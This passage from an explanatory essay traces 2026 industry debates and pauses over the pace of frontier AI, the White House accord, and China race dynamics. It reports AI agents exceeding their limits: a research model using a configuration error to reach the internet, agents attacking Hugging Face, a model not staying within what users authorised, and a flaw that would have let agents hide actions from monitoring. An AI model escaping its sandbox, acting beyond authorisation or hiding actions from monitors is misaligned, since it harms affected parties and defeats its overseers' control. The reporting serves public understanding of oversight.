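2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

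Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would require government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit production. The law usually acts as an external brake, but here it makes a voluntary brake harder to apply.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised similar access for evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a released model, but not from theft or from testing accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

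The essay probably changed OpenAI's decision on evaluators, since Altman's promise came in direct response and copied its terms. It is less clear how much access the evaluators have gained. The newsletter writer Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Even limited access can be useful. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

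### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

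The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. The company therefore decided when the systems were safe enough to restart training, and for three weeks few people outside it could have known about the restart.

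OpenAI paused in response to a specific fault. It barred its training systems from the internet and repaired the flaws before resuming. It did not try to hold AI at its existing level of ability until society was ready for more.

In late September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gives the model as an example of one that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Zvi's *AI #195*, written the week before Thanksgiving, lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models, less than eight weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. If OpenAI solved the problem in GPT-6.2, its safety rule worked as intended, but even then the development of more capable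 models had continued.

On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI also called for a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, since each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that engineers did not plan. Such a requirement would reverse the usual order in 2026, when companies trained first and paused after something went wrong.

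### Washington and Beijing decline to brake

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and on 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Chinese response was also hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's essay gives this reading some support, because he wants to coordinate with China but also to keep advanced chips from it. The Baruch Plan met a similar objection in 1946.

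Three days after his remark about brakes, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
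- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to meet regularly, and the text allows that its measures might later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

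*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement about internal controls, audits and boards, none of which limits how fast a company may improve its models. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have influenced the accord, since the controls specifically cover unintended hacking. Rivalry with China probably explains why it stayed voluntary. In August the White House was planning to vet advanced models before their wide release, according to Siegler, but the accord gave the government no such role.

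### Whether a slowdown would give China the lead

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption behind Trump's argument. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans through means such as training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American companies have already proved, and stealing secrets. The article compares this to a cyclist saving effort by riding close behind the leader.

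If Chinese companies depend on the leader this much, an American slowdown would also slow them. The article considers two policies. In the first, American companies wait longer to release finished models. If they held each model for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. In the second, governments limit how much computing power companies use or how far they automate research, which would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

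A company that gave up half its computing power would lose less ability than the size of the cut might suggest, because each step up in ability requires several times more computing power than the last. If each step took ten times as much, the company would fall behind by only three tenths of a step (log₁₀ 2). A rival short of advanced chips would still struggle to overtake it.

These estimates are untested, since Chinese companies have never had to work without an American leader to follow. The companies might also respond to a slowdown by investing more in their own research. Still, the estimates show that the racing argument depends on how long the slowdown lasts. China would overtake the United States only if the slowdown lasted longer than the American lead plus the time Chinese companies lose by having less to copy. The article also shows why Musk's suggestion appeals to people worried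 about China. Withholding models protects the American lead but lets their developers keep improving them, which is what Amodei wants to slow.

### October to December

Competition continued despite the pauses. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in the week of 19 November, about two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI and Google had new models out that week, and Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2.

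Companies that want to slow down together need some way to measure their speed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one in November, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. *Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave the fragments that actually came next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

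exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as a random choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI published the record of its base models and asked other companies to do the same, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

More efficient training would let a developer get round a limit on computation, but not a limit on how fast perplexity may fall. However, a perplexity limit would apply to the base model, before reinforcement learning and the addition of tools, and the incidents of 2026 involved agents that had both. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, split it into tokens the same way and keep it out of their training data. Otherwise a developer could lower its score by memorising the test, or raise it by choosing harder text.

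On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing pre-training, the first and largest step in building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but says the company must slow down enough to get through this stage safely. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and Amodei said it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

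According to Mathur, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, so it is the best candidate for a decision that warnings alone produced. If rivals do not match the six-week delay and it carries through to release, Anthropic sacrifices half its lead over its nearest rival, assuming that rival is three months behind. If Chinese companies are 6 to 12 months behind, it sacrifices between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over them.

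Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. The effect of this rule depends on how fast AI is improving. In the 17-month acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated, the doubling time falls from four and a half months to about 16 days over nine doublings. If each doubling required one new model, the wait would lengthen the first doubling by a tenth and the ninth by nearly nine tenths. All nine waits together would add about four months. The rule would therefore slow progress only slightly now but greatly during a runaway acceleration, when a delay would be most useful. Obeying it would also put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage then, because a rival without the rule could finish almost two doublings in the time Anthropic took for one.

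Amodei's second essay also proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving AI, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. Zvi supports the idea but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country and company took part, since a pause could be infeasible without being undesirable. An agreement between governments could answer only the objection that a pause is infeasible.

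### Who gains from a slower race

Some commentators suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are already ahead. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's first essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share offering, though he prefers to take the essay at face value. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the companies were asking for restraint while they raised money for larger models.

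The financial motive for slowing down is plausible. According to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an industry survey in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Only 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers. The rest, about $6.5 billion, paid for training, research, free users and other uses. If a slower pace let Anthropic cut this spending by a tenth, it would save about $650 million in half a year. The newspaper concludes that a delay could even please shareholders.

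This suspicion is most justified for agreements between companies (Amodei's second step) and less so for Anthropic's six-week delay. A company that slows down alone saves money but risks losing customers to whoever overtakes it. If all the leaders slow down together, as in a cartel, each saves money without that risk.

He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he does not want compliance with AI legislation to shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection through regulation would normally want both that law and that shield. Audits and resident evaluators would still burden a new competitor more than Anthropic, because the competitor would have less revenue to pay for them. A regulator could reduce this advantage by funding the evaluators through a charge on revenue. A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, as seat belt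 makers do, so a profit motive does not settle whether the danger is real.

### Who could release the brake

The table lists how long each restraint lasted. In every case where a company slowed down, it also decided when to speed up again.

| Restraint | Apparent trigger | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Pause requested in March 2023 | open letter | nobody began it |
| Anthropic's promise to pause without adequate safeguards | its own policy | 29 months, then withdrawn |
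| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | the attack and Astra's test results | until 28 August |
| Slower development of Astra | test results | 25 days until OpenAI announced the release |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | probably incidents in tests | several weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in September | a model reached the internet | 11 days |
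| GPT-6.1 Astra | test results | still held back in November, when its successor was out |
| Anthropic's delay in pre-training | no incident | at least 6 weeks, until January |

No court or government ordered these restraints. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" about the Astra delay. The closest thing to an external brake was SB 53, in force since January 2026, which allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer ignores its own safety framework. This gives OpenAI's framework some legal force, but OpenAI can rewrite the framework, and the penalty is tiny compared with what the company spends on a model.

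Outsiders influenced the decisions in other ways, by providing information. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been unable to detect the intrusion or unwilling to publish it, OpenAI might have discovered the problem later, or after a more serious attack. Evaluators also found weaknesses that OpenAI then said it had repaired. Such information can make a company want to stop, but it doesn't give outsiders the power to stop the company.

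### What the sequence shows about cause

Laboratories heard warnings about losing control of AI for more than three years before they announced any of the pauses in the table. The first pause came within about five weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. That timing may suggest that the attack caused the pause, but how strongly is an open question.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that incidents drive pauses, and that if they do, an attack like this one leads to a pause within five weeks 60 per cent of the time. If incidents make no difference, assume pauses happen at a steady rate. There was one pause in the 40 months after the 2023 letter, so the chance of one in any given five weeks would be about 3 per cent. A pause within five weeks of the attack, as observed, is therefore about 21 times as likely if incidents drive pauses, and the person should become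 about 95 per cent confident that they do.

But laboratories may pause in secret, just as OpenAI resumed without telling anyone for three weeks. If there were really ten pauses in those 40 months, the chance of one in any given five weeks is about 25 per cent, and the person should end up only about 71 per cent confident. The calculation also cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effects of other changes in the same weeks. Astra's test results arrived, and Amodei dates the drastic acceleration of AI research to about the same summer. Any of these might have led a company to slow down.

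The September pause is better evidence because both its start and its end were tied to the incident. OpenAI stopped when a model got out, fixed the weaknesses that might let another one out, and started again. A company that had paused for fear of a distant point of no return would have had no reason to resume 11 days later.

Three years of warnings may still have had an effect, by producing rules that went unused until an incident or a test triggered them. OpenAI wrote the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when public concern about catastrophic AI was high, and the framework specified how the company should respond when Astra's test results arrived in August 2026. To check whether warnings had this effect, researchers would need to compare companies that had such rules with similar companies that did not, after comparable incidents. They may never have enough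 cases, because there are only a handful of leading developers and they all watch one another.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next generation of models is a smaller test. Amodei says the company has raised the standards it must meet before it starts. If it misses them in January, waiting longer would show that the standards constrain it, while starting anyway would show that the delay only changed the date.
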